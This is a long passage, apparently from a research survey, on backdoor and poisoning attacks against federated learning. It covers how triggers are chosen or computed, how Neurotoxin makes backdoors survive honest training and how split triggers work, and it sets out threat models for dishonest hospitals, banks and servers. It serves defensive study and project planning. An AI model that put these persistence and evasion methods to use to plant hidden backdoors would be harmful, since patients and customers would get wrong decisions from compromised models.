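Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain the erasure in *Neurotoxin* using the example of a single parameter, much like the one in the hospital example. The attacker has moved this parameter to a value the backdoor needs. If the honest task also uses it, any later update may move it back, so the chance that the backdoor has survived falls with every round.

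How much this hinders an attacker depends on what honest training does to a half-finished backdoor. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, study a related arrangement in which a model's owner gives each training step to one outside trainer, so that updates follow one another and the owner averages nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that a given step goes to a malicious trainer, and $\tau$ the number of poisoned steps the backdoor needs. In the attacker's best case, honest steps don't undo its progress, and planting the backdoor takes $\tau/p$ steps on average. In the worst case, each honest step wipes the progress out, so the attacker needs $\tau$ poisoned steps in a row. By the usual formula for such runs, the average wait is then

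$$\frac{1-p^{\tau}}{p^{\tau}(1-p)}$$

If a tenth of the steps go to malicious trainers and the backdoor needs five poisoned steps, planting it takes an average of 50 steps in the best case and about 111,000 in the worst. Real training presumably falls between the two. The calculation doesn't apply directly to ten hospitals that train together, because the malicious hospital and the nine honest ones all take part in every round.

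Neurotoxin, an attack from Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, tries to make the backdoor last. It relies on most of the change in an honest round falling on a small number of parameters. The attacker looks at how the shared model changed in the previous round, avoids the parameters that changed most and trains the backdoor into the others. Honest participants' updates are then less likely to overwrite it.

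In one word-prediction task, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds before its success rate fell below 50%, while a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 67. The difference was large for triggers that often appear in honest participants' own data. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor 122. In a larger test with 100 devices per round, where only one update in 2,000 came from the attacker, they lasted 56 and 154 rounds. The server limited the size of updates in all these experiments, so the attack did not depend on sending very large ones.

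Later work gives some reason for caution about these gains. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the malicious participants trained on the same data. When their data differed, they selected different parameters, some of which honest training did use. A single malicious hospital would not have to coordinate its choice of parameters with anyone. Dao and colleagues also report that the original experiments used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor, which could have inflated the results. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, a Neurotoxin attacker did worse than a plain one, although they warn that their adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original.

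The speed of a backdoor attack also depends on the share of each averaged update that the server applies to the model. Dao and colleagues found that with a large share, the backdoor took hold faster, but honest updates also removed it faster once the attack stopped. A small share slowed both. They recommend a share between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

All of this assumes that honest training continues after the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had phone models in mind, which participants keep updating while people use them. A chest-scan classifier may instead train for an agreed number of rounds and then stay fixed. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew when training would end could poison the last steps and avoid the erasure, and their defence depends on keeping the schedule secret. Partners in a hospital project could easily know the schedule, since they have to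 plan staff and computing time around it, so the natural fading of backdoors offers such projects little protection.

### Added marks, natural features and computed patterns

The white square is an artificial mark that someone has to add to the image file before the model sees it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested a mark of this kind. Model replacement successfully planted the backdoor, but the attacker had to include about 20,000 ordinary images in training to keep the model from labelling nearly everything as a bird. With data poisoning alone, the success rate stayed at 10%, the same as guessing, because a tenth of the images in the dataset are birds.

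For natural triggers, the researchers used features already present in the photographs: green paint on a car (30 images), racing stripes on a car (21) and a striped wall behind a car (12). The striped wall worked better than the green paint. The researchers suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' images, so honest training overwrites the backdoor sooner. The word-prediction results fit this explanation, as backdoors with common trigger sentences also tended to disappear faster.

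Other researchers have used even rarer inputs, which honest participants hardly ever have, to create edge-case backdoors. One standard example makes a classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. Li and colleagues explain that such backdoors are hard to remove because honest participants have few correctly labelled examples to train against them. A backdoor tied to the implant that only one of ten hospitals uses would be hard to remove for the same reason, since training at the other nine would not contradict it.

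An attacker can also edit a natural-looking trigger into images. For *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues used an image-editing model to put sunglasses on people in portraits and labelled the results "black hair". Each of the two malicious participants had 300 edited portraits among its 1,000 images. For the traffic signs, they added a small blue hat above a stop sign and labelled the image as a different sign. Anyone could later set off these backdoors with real sunglasses or a hat on a signpost, without access to the camera or its software.

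This difference affects who could exploit a backdoor. To use the white square, someone needs to alter scans between the scanner and the classifier. A backdoor tied to an implant misdiagnoses every patient who has the implant, and the attacker can't choose among them. In banking the distinction is less clear, because a criminal can deliberately create a trigger that is also a genuine transaction. If he knows that a fraud model ignores transfers with a certain unusual combination of amounts, he can make those transfers.

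In some recent attacks, the attacker computes the trigger instead of picking one, by searching for a pattern that the current model already tends to associate with the desired label. The attacker then trains the backdoor on that pattern, which makes it easier for the model to learn and harder for honest participants' training to remove. In A3FL, published in 2023, the attacker also estimates how the shared model will change and chooses a pattern that should survive the change. IBA, from the same year, generates a separate faint change for each image.

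Dao and colleagues compared these attacks under plain averaging. The attacker controlled a tenth of the participants, and the server selected participants at random. The attack lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack. The table gives the average success rate near the end of the attack and the number of rounds after the attack in which the rate stayed above 50%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | Handwriting: success | Handwriting: lifespan |
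|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Rare natural images (edge cases) | 46.6% | 0 rounds | 91.6% | 198 rounds |
| Computed pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 rounds | 60.1% | 40 rounds |
| Computed for each image (IBA) | 100% | 299 rounds | 97.6% | 299 rounds |

A lifespan of 299 rounds means the backdoor was still working when measurement ended. IBA did best on both datasets, but A3FL was no better than a fixed pattern on handwriting. Dao and colleagues think small greyscale images leave too little room for a good computed pattern. Rare natural images did much better on handwriting than on CIFAR-10, where their success rate peaked at barely 50%. A single ranking of triggers would therefore be misleading, and neither dataset contains medical scans.

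The high success rates for computed patterns also need correcting. On CIFAR-10, such a trigger succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. That part of its success comes from acting as an adversarial example, and only the rest comes from the backdoor. Dao and colleagues also found a bug in A3FL's published code that allowed pixel values no real image can have. Fixing it made the attack significantly weaker.

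### Several attackers and split triggers

Several malicious participants can split a trigger between them. In 2020 Xie and colleagues proposed this as the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious participant trains on one piece of the trigger. For example, four hospitals could each add one short bar to their scans, and anyone who later added all four bars to a scan would activate the backdoor. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was more effective, more persistent and harder to detect than one by a single attacker using the whole trigger. Many later attacks built on the idea, and researchers often use it as a standard test of defences.

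Dao and colleagues could not confirm the split trigger's advantage. When the server selected participants at random, the split trigger reached only 37.8% on CIFAR-10, against 58.2% for an unsplit pattern with the same number of pixels. They attribute this to timing, because the original image experiments had forced all the attackers into every round of the repeated attack. When they did something similar, the split trigger improved.

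Lian and colleagues found a more basic problem in November 2026. The original comparison tested four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the whole trigger. The four attackers also sent more poisoned updates, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger. None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed had compared split and whole triggers using the same attackers.

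They made that comparison themselves in 875 paired runs, in which the competing attacks had the same participants, data and order of selection. In the main experiment there were 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The basic versions of the attack were:

- one attacker with the whole trigger;
- four attackers, each with the whole trigger;
- four attackers, each with one piece.

Using several attackers instead of one, each with the whole trigger, raised the attack success rate in every configuration and every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain came from a test with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the average gain in the main experiment was at most 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned. Without equal tuning, the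 split could appear much worse, by up to 56.1 points in one case, because the attackers had trained too briefly for the model to learn the pieces.

The number of poisoned updates seems to matter more than the number of attackers who send them. Lian and colleagues also repeated the original one-shot experiment, in which four attackers send one multiplied update each. A single attacker who sent four such updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers with the whole trigger. This is a concern for small federations, where one hospital that trains in every round can send as many poisoned updates as a whole group of phones.

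Splitting the trigger helped or hurt depending on where the pieces were. On CIFAR-10 with one common network, measured 100 honest rounds after the attack, four bars close together did 9.6 points worse than the whole trigger. With the same bars in the four corners of the image, the split version did 16.6 points better. Moving the bars hardly affected attackers who used the whole trigger, so the improvement came from combining splitting with distance. Lian and colleagues don't know why the corners work so well, and their test changed both the distance between the pieces and their position in the image at once.

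All of their models trained on separate pieces of the trigger also responded when some pieces were missing. In a typical model trained this way, the best single piece was 86% as effective as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in a model trained on the whole trigger. A split attack therefore plants several partly working triggers, and even a hospital that learned the full pattern would also have to test each piece separately.

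The study covers only patches on images, and these comparisons all used plain averaging. Lian and colleagues ran each configuration five times and designed 365 of the 875 runs, including those with pieces in the corners, after seeing the main results. The finding that more poisoned updates make a stronger attack probably holds more widely, because it is unsurprising and very consistent. The effect of layout is much less certain outside images, and it has no obvious equivalent when several banks split a trigger among the fields of a transaction record.

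## What attackers are assumed to control and know

The attacks described so far differ in what the attacker must control or know. Model replacement requires control of the training software, because the attacker has to multiply the update. Neurotoxin requires access to the shared models from successive rounds, and a split trigger requires several participants who have agreed on the pieces. Researchers set out such requirements in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and controls. A defence that works under one threat model can fail under another, so anyone planning a project should read a paper's threat model before its results.

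Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, classify attackers by objective, knowledge and capability. They developed the scheme for untargeted poisoning, but it suits backdoors too if the objective is changed. A new project also needs to consider how many participants the attacker controls and whether those participants cooperate.

### What the attacker wants

In this scheme, an attack on integrity causes errors while normal service continues, and an attack on availability degrades the service for legitimate users. The attacker may target a particular set of inputs or nearly all of them, and may want a specific wrong label or accept any wrong label. The white square is an attack on integrity that works on any scan, because anyone can add a square to any image. A backdoor tied to an implant affects only patients who have that implant. Shejwalkar and colleagues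 say such semantic backdoors can violate either integrity or availability. This makes sense, because patients with the implant get worse service even though nobody has altered their scans.

These objectives all concern poisoning. A project also has to consider attackers who want to learn about patients or customers rather than change the model.

### What the attacker knows

Shejwalkar and colleagues call an attacker "whitebox" if they can read the shared model's parameters and outputs, and "nobox" if they can read neither. Someone who controls a hospital's training software receives the model in every round, while a technician who can only edit the image archive never receives it.

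Other works use these terms differently. The 2024 survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* treats participants as "grey-box" attackers, while Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The same dishonest hospital could therefore be white-box in one paper and grey-box in another.

Attackers usually know only their own data. Some untargeted attacks also require the honest participants' updates, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical. The attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant before computing its own update, and might then miss the deadline.

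After the round, however, a participant can often work out the total of the others' updates. In the earlier ten-hospital example, the attacker sent +0.40 and the shared parameter moved by 0.049. If the attacker knows the server takes a plain average, it can compute 10 × 0.049 − 0.40 = 0.09, which is the sum of the nine honest updates. In a federation of two banks, the same calculation gives one bank the other's exact update.

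The attacker may also know the rule the server uses to combine updates. *FAROS* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes it does. *POLAR* (2025), which proposes an attack, assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture and training procedure but not how the defence is configured. Ten hospitals would presumably agree on the combining rule together, so a defence that relies on hiding it from members is a poor choice for them.

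### Access and timing

An attacker who controls only the data can send only updates that the normal software computes from it. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to x, or how fast the result changes as x changes, is always 0 or 1. No poisoned record can make the software compute a gradient of 5, but an attacker who controls the software can write 5 into the update.

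Many attacks use access to both the training data and the training process. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), several agencies train a shared model to detect unusual events in surveillance video. The attacker controls one agency, changes labels and adjusts training settings such as the learning rate. The server is honest but receives only model updates, so it can't check the videos or the labels.

An attacker can poison a participant once before training or adapt the attack from round to round. Shejwalkar and colleagues call these modes offline and online, and warn that the effect of an offline attack may fade quickly. Fading seems less likely in a hospital consortium, where the software may train on the same poisoned archive in every round. An attacker can also act after training, when people use the model, and in vertical federated learning it may need to act only then.

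### How many participants the attacker controls

*STAIN-FL* assumes one dishonest participant, while *POLAR* assumes that the attacker controls less than 10% of participants. In a consortium of ten or fewer hospitals, one dishonest member is at least 10% of the participants, so *POLAR*'s threat model does not cover this case.

*FAROS* assumes that most of the participants selected in each round are honest, which is a stronger requirement than an honest majority overall. If 30 of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least half of those drawn are malicious in about 14% of rounds.

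Many attack papers assume more malicious participation than random selection is likely to produce. Chen and colleagues consider a federation of 100 participants in which the server selects ten per round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control at least 71 participants to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected. The figure is 69 if the server cannot pick the same participant twice in a round. The chance that the server selects one particular attacker in five given consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

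This objection does not apply when ten hospitals all train in every round, but it shows why a paper should report how often the attackers took part. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that use the distributed backdoor attack as a test. Four do not report how many participants carried it out, and eight do not specify whether the server selected those participants at random or the experiment forced them to take part.

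Attackers who control several participants may coordinate them. Lian and colleagues distinguish attackers who agree on their roles in advance from those who exchange information in every round. Exchanging information in every round requires a separate communication channel and simultaneous participation. Two dishonest banks could easily agree on a trigger once, but adjusting their updates together for fifty rounds would take much more work. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that malicious participants can share both data and updates.

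### Two standard attackers

Two kinds of access, two levels of knowledge and two modes of timing give eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them practical:

- **Data poisoning without access to the model, carried out once before training.** The technician who adds white squares to the archive is an example.
- **Model poisoning with access to the model, adapted from round to round.** An intruder who controls a hospital's training software is an example.

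The paper's text and table number these two in opposite ways, so it is safer to refer to them by name.

Three reasons rule out the other six. Anyone who can tamper with the update can also read the model, so model poisoning without access to the model does not occur. An attacker who has broken into enough phones to see the model in most rounds has no reason to settle for poisoning data or acting only once. An attacker who cannot see the model cannot adapt its data to it.

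This reasoning applies better to phones than to hospitals. A hospital researcher may have permission to read the shared model but not to change the training software. The researcher could use the model to compute a trigger, as in A3FL or IBA, and add it to data in the archive. The scheme excludes this kind of attack, data poisoning with access to the model, but a hospital consortium should probably include it in its threat model.

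### Who the attacker can be

The attacker may be a member organisation. Shejwalkar and colleagues give competing banks as an example of participants who do not trust one another. A dishonest bank controls its own data, software and updates, and legitimately receives the shared model.

An insider may attack without the organisation's knowledge. A records clerk can probably change only data, while an engineer who maintains the training software can change the update. An outsider who steals an account gains whatever access that account has.

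Some outsiders can poison training data without breaking into the bank's systems. A fraudster with ordinary bank accounts creates training records by making payments. The bank decides whether to label each payment as fraud, so the fraudster has to make payments that the bank will label the way the fraudster wants.

One party can also pose as several participants by using invented identities, called Sybils. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) considers an attacker who can open any number of accounts and choose the update each one sends. The updates may be identical, slightly varied to avoid looking like copies, or computed from realistic data with inverted labels. If all hospitals have equal weight and nine are honest, an attacker who registers three false hospitals has 25% of the total weight, and one who registers nine has half.

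Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude Sybils (fake participants) from their analysis. They argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. A fake hospital would also struggle to join a consortium whose members negotiate with each other, though open networks may be easier to enter.

A supplier can attack through the starting model or the software. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that manipulates the random numbers used in training to worsen a model's results on chosen classes. If all ten hospitals install software with a hidden backdoor, the supplier in effect controls ten participants, even though every hospital is honest, so a defence that requires an honest majority would offer no protection.

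### Curious servers and malicious servers

*The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, distinguishes two kinds of untrustworthy server. One kind, the honest-but-curious server, follows the protocol but tries to infer private information from the updates it receives. Its operator could save every update and study it later, and the hospitals would see nothing unusual. This kind of server threatens confidentiality but not integrity, because it averages the updates correctly. The survey applies the same distinction to participants.

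A malicious server also breaks the protocol. In *No More Guessing* (2026), the server changes the parameters of the model it sends out so that the returned updates reveal training data. The participants load the model without checking it. The server cannot change the model's structure, for instance by adding layers, and it knows only the range of values each feature in the data can take. Several earlier attacks also gave the server a public dataset.

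*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) warns that a malicious server could also simulate a large number of devices or deliberately select ones that an attacker already controls. This can defeat secure aggregation. If the server invented nine of ten participants, it can subtract their updates from the sum to obtain the only real one. It could also use these powers to give a backdoor far more weight than the attacker's true share of participants would allow.

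Projects can assume that the server is somewhere between fully honest and fully malicious. Kairouz and colleagues raise the possibility of a server that could cheat but would very probably be caught, which would damage its operator's reputation or legal status. This assumption may be reasonable for a university hospital or a payment network if someone checks the server's behavior.

### Attackers in three federations

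The table applies these distinctions to three kinds of project. It leaves aside how likely each attacker is.

| Federation | Possible attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals | Technician with access to the image archive | One hospital's scans | That hospital's images and labels |
| Ten hospitals | Intruder in one hospital's training computer | That hospital's scans, and the shared model in every round | One of the ten updates in every round |
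| Ten hospitals | Operator of the server | Every update, unless secure aggregation hides it | The shared model that all hospitals receive |
| Competing banks | Dishonest member bank | Its own transactions, and the shared model in every round | Its own data and updates |
| Competing banks | Fraudster with ordinary accounts | Whether a payment goes through | Payments, but not their labels |
| Competing banks | Supplier of the training software | Potentially all data that the software handles | The code at every bank that installs it |
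| Phone network | Owner of hijacked or fake phones | The shared model whenever the server selects one of them | Those phones' updates |
| Phone network | Insider at the app's maker | Potentially the data and updates of all phones | The app and probably the server |

The last row comes from a remark by Shejwalkar and colleagues. An app insider is one of the more plausible attackers who could reach a tenth or more of all phones, but would probably control the server too. Most poisoning research assumes an honest server, so it leaves this insider out.

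### Attackers in vertical training

In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different facts about the same people, and an attacker may have no labels to falsify. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurer that wants to predict applicants' risk using data from a health centre and a maker of wearable devices. Training on one person works as follows:

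1. The health centre and the device maker each run their data about the person through their own part of the model. Each sends the insurer the result, a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. The insurer joins the embeddings, predicts the risk with its own part of the model and compares the prediction with the label, which only it holds.
3. The insurer tells each company how its embedding should change to improve the prediction, and each company adjusts its part of the model.

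A dishonest device maker therefore sees neither the labels nor the insurer's part of the model. In other ways it has an easier task than a dishonest hospital in ordinary federated learning. It can write a trigger directly into the embedding, so the trigger doesn't have to look like a plausible heart rate. It also takes part whenever the insurer uses the model, so it can activate the backdoor itself.

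Zhao and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they reviewed is feasible without information about the task that an attacker would not normally have. Some need at least one training example known to belong to the desired class. Others need to know all the classes or see the finished model's output. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a practical attacker would instead sort the training records into groups that seem to share a label, without knowing what the labels mean, and plant a separate trigger for each group. After deployment, the attacker would try the triggers and observe their effects.

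Their threat model may understate what an attacker in a regulated sector would know. A health centre in the European Union needs a legal basis for using patient data, so it would normally know what the insurer wants to predict, even if it saw no labels. It might also guess which patients the insurer would consider high-risk.

Existing attacks work much better on some datasets than on others. When Zhao and colleagues tested them in a common set-up, one attack succeeded 99% of the time on a dataset with two classes but only 7% of the time on one with 18. On a set of satellite images, nearly all the attacks worked best when the class the attacker wanted was the most common one. An insurer whose applicants are mostly low-risk might therefore be particularly exposed to an attack that labels a high-risk applicant as low-risk.

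*Is the Trigger Essential?* assumes a different attacker, who follows the protocol throughout training and sends false embeddings only when the insurer uses the model. The attacker starts without labels and first tries to infer them. The paper calls this a backdoor attack, but it is closer to evasion because nobody has trained hidden behaviour into the model. Checks on training would therefore not detect it.

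### Comparison with NIST's taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, covers attacks on all kinds of machine learning. It sorts attacks on predictive models, such as the chest-scan classifier, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, so it includes attackers who only want to learn secrets.

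It lists six capabilities, most of which match attackers from the table:

- **Training data control:** the technician can insert or change training records.
- **Model control:** the intruder can send malicious updates.
- **Source code control:** the supplier can change the training software.
- **Testing data control:** someone can add the white square to a scan after training.
- **Query access:** a user can submit inputs and see the model's answers.
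- **Label limit:** this is really a restriction, and it describes the fraudster, who can create records but not choose their labels.

NIST uses "model poisoning" for both malicious updates and tampering by a supplier. The EU AI Act defines the term more narrowly, referring to pre-trained components, so it is unclear whether a dishonest participant's update counts under the Act.

NIST's taxonomy has no separate dimension for how many participants an attacker controls, whether attackers collude or whether they adapt between rounds. It also helps little with dishonest servers, because it limits its discussion of privacy to attacks on deployed models, while a server that reconstructs scans from updates does so during training. Hospitals in a federation could use NIST's terms for goals and capabilities and add the number of attackers, their cooperation and the honesty of the server.

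### Why confidentiality and integrity papers assume different attackers

Research on confidentiality often treats the server as the attacker and the participants as its victims, as in *No More Guessing*, while research on integrity usually reverses these roles. *STAIN-FL* assumes an honest server, and *FAROS* assumes that attackers cannot interfere with how the server combines updates. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* notes that most work assumes a trustworthy server.

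The defences explain much of this difference. A server can compare and filter individual updates only if the hospitals let it see them, so papers on filtering tend to assume that the server will not misuse what it sees. A paper on hiding updates can set aside poisoned updates by assuming that all participants are honest, but a real project still has to deal with them.

Cryptographic methods and backdoor filters can both rely on an honest majority, but "honest" means different things in the two fields. Some cryptographic methods need enough participants who follow the protocol and do not help the server uncover the others' updates. A hospital that correctly encrypts a poisoned update is honest in this sense, even though it is the attacker a backdoor filter is meant to stop. A consortium therefore cannot infer from a cryptographic paper's assumption of 80% honest participants that 80% of the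 updates are safe.

Chen and colleagues note that attacks that multiply the malicious update often rely on secure aggregation to hide it from the server. More than half of the industrial platforms in their survey do not offer secure aggregation, so on those platforms the server could see the oversized update.

Kairouz and colleagues leave open whether projects should expect one attacker to compromise both the server and a large number of devices. In a small consortium, one attacker can control both the server and a participant without breaking into either. If one of the ten hospitals also runs the server and is dishonest, it can read the other nine updates and send a poisoned one of its own.

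## Whether these attackers are realistic in hospitals and banks

Researchers disagree about how likely these attackers are. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that papers on poisoning assume far more compromised participants than a real federation would contain. They considered banks and hospitals especially unlikely to attack. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) that ordinary hospital staff could plant a backdoor with a few hundred records and go unnoticed for months.

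Neither side's evidence matches a consortium of ten hospitals very well. The sceptics' experiments mostly simulate phones and don't include backdoors, and most of the evidence on the other side comes from models trained in one place.

### The case that attackers are rare

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the settings used in earlier papers on untargeted poisoning with ranges they considered practical. They based those ranges on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, so the ranges reflect informed opinion rather than counts of real attackers.

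| | Earlier papers | Practical, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised participants | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning |
| All participants | 50 to 100 | Thousands to ten billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations |
| Taking part in one round | All | A small fraction of devices, or all organisations |
| Attack on organisations | Model poisoning | Data poisoning only |

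Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the participants. Even the 0.01% limit for model poisoning would require 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate about $25 per phone, so the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to update the malicious software as the app changes, and they point out that such a team could use the same access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

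They then attacked simulated federations of up to 34,000 devices. With plain averaging, accuracy on handwriting fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of devices poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% poisoned their updates. Those figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives drops of about five and two points. On shopping records, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and model poisoning by nine.

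Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, which seems generous. In a federation of 34,000 devices, 0.01% is three or four, and most operators would worry if so few could cause a loss of ten points. Their view has stronger support from runs in which the server limited the size of each update. In those runs, the attacks caused a loss of less than one point even when 1% of the devices were malicious.

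Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for models that detect spam text messages and malicious Android apps. Data poisoning reduced accuracy by at most 0.14% and model poisoning by at most 1.52%. But even sceptics do not agree on how many attackers are realistic. Bi, Li and colleagues considered up to 5% of participants practical for data poisoning and up to 1% for model poisoning, which are 50 and 100 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues set.

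Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that all trained in every round. The attackers were a small percentage of the organisations' customers or patients, who supplied false data. The attack had no effect in the simulation, even with plain averaging, whether the attackers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. The researchers did not test an organisation that tampers with its own updates, because they had already ruled out that attack as impractical.

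### Why these results say little about backdoors

Both papers tested only untargeted poisoning, and Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an attack by how far it lowered the shared model's best accuracy. A perfect backdoor would leave that accuracy almost unchanged, so by this measure it would look like a failed attack.

They chose untargeted poisoning because it affects every user and can go unnoticed, since an operator who has never seen the model reach 85% accuracy may not realise that 80% is too low. They also considered it the harder attack to carry out. It probably is, but that limits what the results can show about backdoors. To lower accuracy in general, an attacker has to change the model's answers on ordinary scans, and training at every honest hospital pushes those answers back towards the correct ones. A backdoor changes only the answers to inputs that honest hospitals rarely or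 never have.

The paper's appendix includes evidence of this difference, citing earlier work in which changing labels alone was enough to insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. The same technique had no effect, even on an undefended federation, when used to lower overall accuracy. The sceptics' measurements of damage therefore do not apply to backdoors, although their argument about the number of attackers may still apply.

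### Six backdoor attacks under harder conditions

Chen and colleagues share much of this scepticism, but they did test backdoors. They simulated 100 participants, and the server picked ten at random in each round. Between 1% and 10% of participants were malicious, and none could multiply their updates. The server used plain averaging without any defence, since that is what most platforms offer.

Chen and colleagues tested six attacks on images: model replacement, the distributed backdoor attack, Neurotoxin, A3FL, edge cases and CerP, in which several attackers coordinate their poisoning. On text and tables, they ran all but A3FL and CerP, which their software could not apply to those types of data.

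Chen and colleagues ran every attack under "ideal" and "practical" conditions. Under ideal conditions, participants had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, the share of each label varied between participants, slower devices trained less, and some updates never arrived. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training, so that a lucky final round would not inflate the result, and also measured how much the rate fluctuated.

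Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under ideal conditions. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the data:

- **Hospital records.** Texas100 contains 67,330 discharge records from Texas hospitals. Edge cases, which use rare inputs as triggers, remained consistently effective. The distributed attack, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse at every share of attackers.
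- **Shopping records.** On Purchase100, the distributed attack did very well at one share of attackers but not at others. At that same share, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed, so an operator would have noticed. Model replacement mostly failed.
- **Images and text.** On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding attackers did not reliably make an attack stronger, and success often fluctuated from round to round, even for some of the more effective attacks. Suppose a backdoor's success rate is 90% after half of the rounds and 10% after the other half. A paper that reports only the last round would give either 90% or 10%, depending on which kind of round came last. An attacker who couldn't predict when the hospitals would stop training would face the same uncertainty.

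Model replacement unsurprisingly performed poorly, because it depends on multiplying the update. The edge-case attack on hospital records is more worrying because it worked without ideal conditions, and a rare combination of diagnoses is a natural trigger that few participants could test for.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between ideal and practical conditions partly to the random selection of participants. But the paper defines these conditions as differing only in data, devices and connections, so random selection can't explain the gap if the server selected participants at random in both. The paper also doesn't specify the triggers, the labels the attackers wanted or the share of local data they poisoned, so other researchers would struggle to work out why an attack failed.

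Of the 14 platforms in the survey mentioned earlier, only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic project Flower list a defence against poisoned updates. WeBank, a Chinese bank that has used federated learning to predict credit risk, developed the platform FATE. FATE offers three kinds of cryptographic protection for confidentiality but lists no defence against poisoning.

Twelve of the 14 do offer differential privacy, which usually limits the size of each update as well as adding noise, so a project that turned it on might gain some protection as a side effect. Providers may have left out specific defences because they consider attacks unlikely or because the defences are slow and complicated, but the survey doesn't show which.

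### One hospital in ten

Random selection greatly weakens an attacker who controls a few phones, but it offers no protection in a consortium where everyone trains in every round. The table compares the influence of a single malicious participant in each of four federations over 500 rounds, assuming equal weights. The last column multiplies the number of rounds by the participant's weight, so a value of 1 is equivalent to full control of the average for one round.

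| Federation | Rounds with the attacker | Weight in each of them | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals, all selected | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| 50 banks, all selected | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| 100 participants, 10 selected | about 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 34,000 phones, 50 selected | fewer than 1 | 2% | 0.015 |

The hospital has ten times the influence of a participant in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, five times that of one organisation in the 50-member simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, and more than 3,000 times that of a phone. It also sends an update in every round, so there are no rounds of purely honest training to erase the backdoor.

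The sceptics' percentages, such as 0.1%, can't be applied to a group of ten hospitals, because a single malicious hospital is already 10% of the participants. That share would be an absurd assumption for a phone network. *Federated Art Chase* tests ten participants with none, one, three, five or all of them malicious. One in ten is a sensible case for a hospital consortium to study. Three or more would require hospitals to collude, or one attacker to break into several of them or control a shared supplier.

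Random selection is also less of an obstacle when there are many attackers. The range that Chen and colleagues consider practical goes up to ten malicious participants in 100. At that level, about 67% of rounds include at least one attacker among the ten participants selected.

The more members a consortium has, the more likely it is that at least one is compromised. Suppose each hospital independently has a 2% chance of having an attacker during the project. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. Among ten hospitals, the chance of at least one attacker is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 71 sites, as in FeTS, it is about 76%, but an attacker at one site would have less influence because each site would have only 1.4% of the weight.

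### Contracts and professional software

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning among organisations is impractical because the attacker would need lasting control of a bank's or hospital's systems. These organisations have contracts with each other and employ professional staff to maintain their software. Several partners would have to collude and risk breaking the contract, or one would have to hack another and risk prosecution. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast such lasting control with ordinary data breaches, which they say are brief and can only steal information.

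The argument is convincing for a hospital as an institution. Its managers would gain little from a backdoor in a classifier that their own doctors use, and could lose a great deal. But a contract between hospitals doesn't bind an intruder, and a technician with a grudge can break it without the managers' knowledge. A contract also deters people only if they expect to be caught, which is fairly unlikely when the backdoor passes accuracy tests and nobody in the federation can see anyone else's data.

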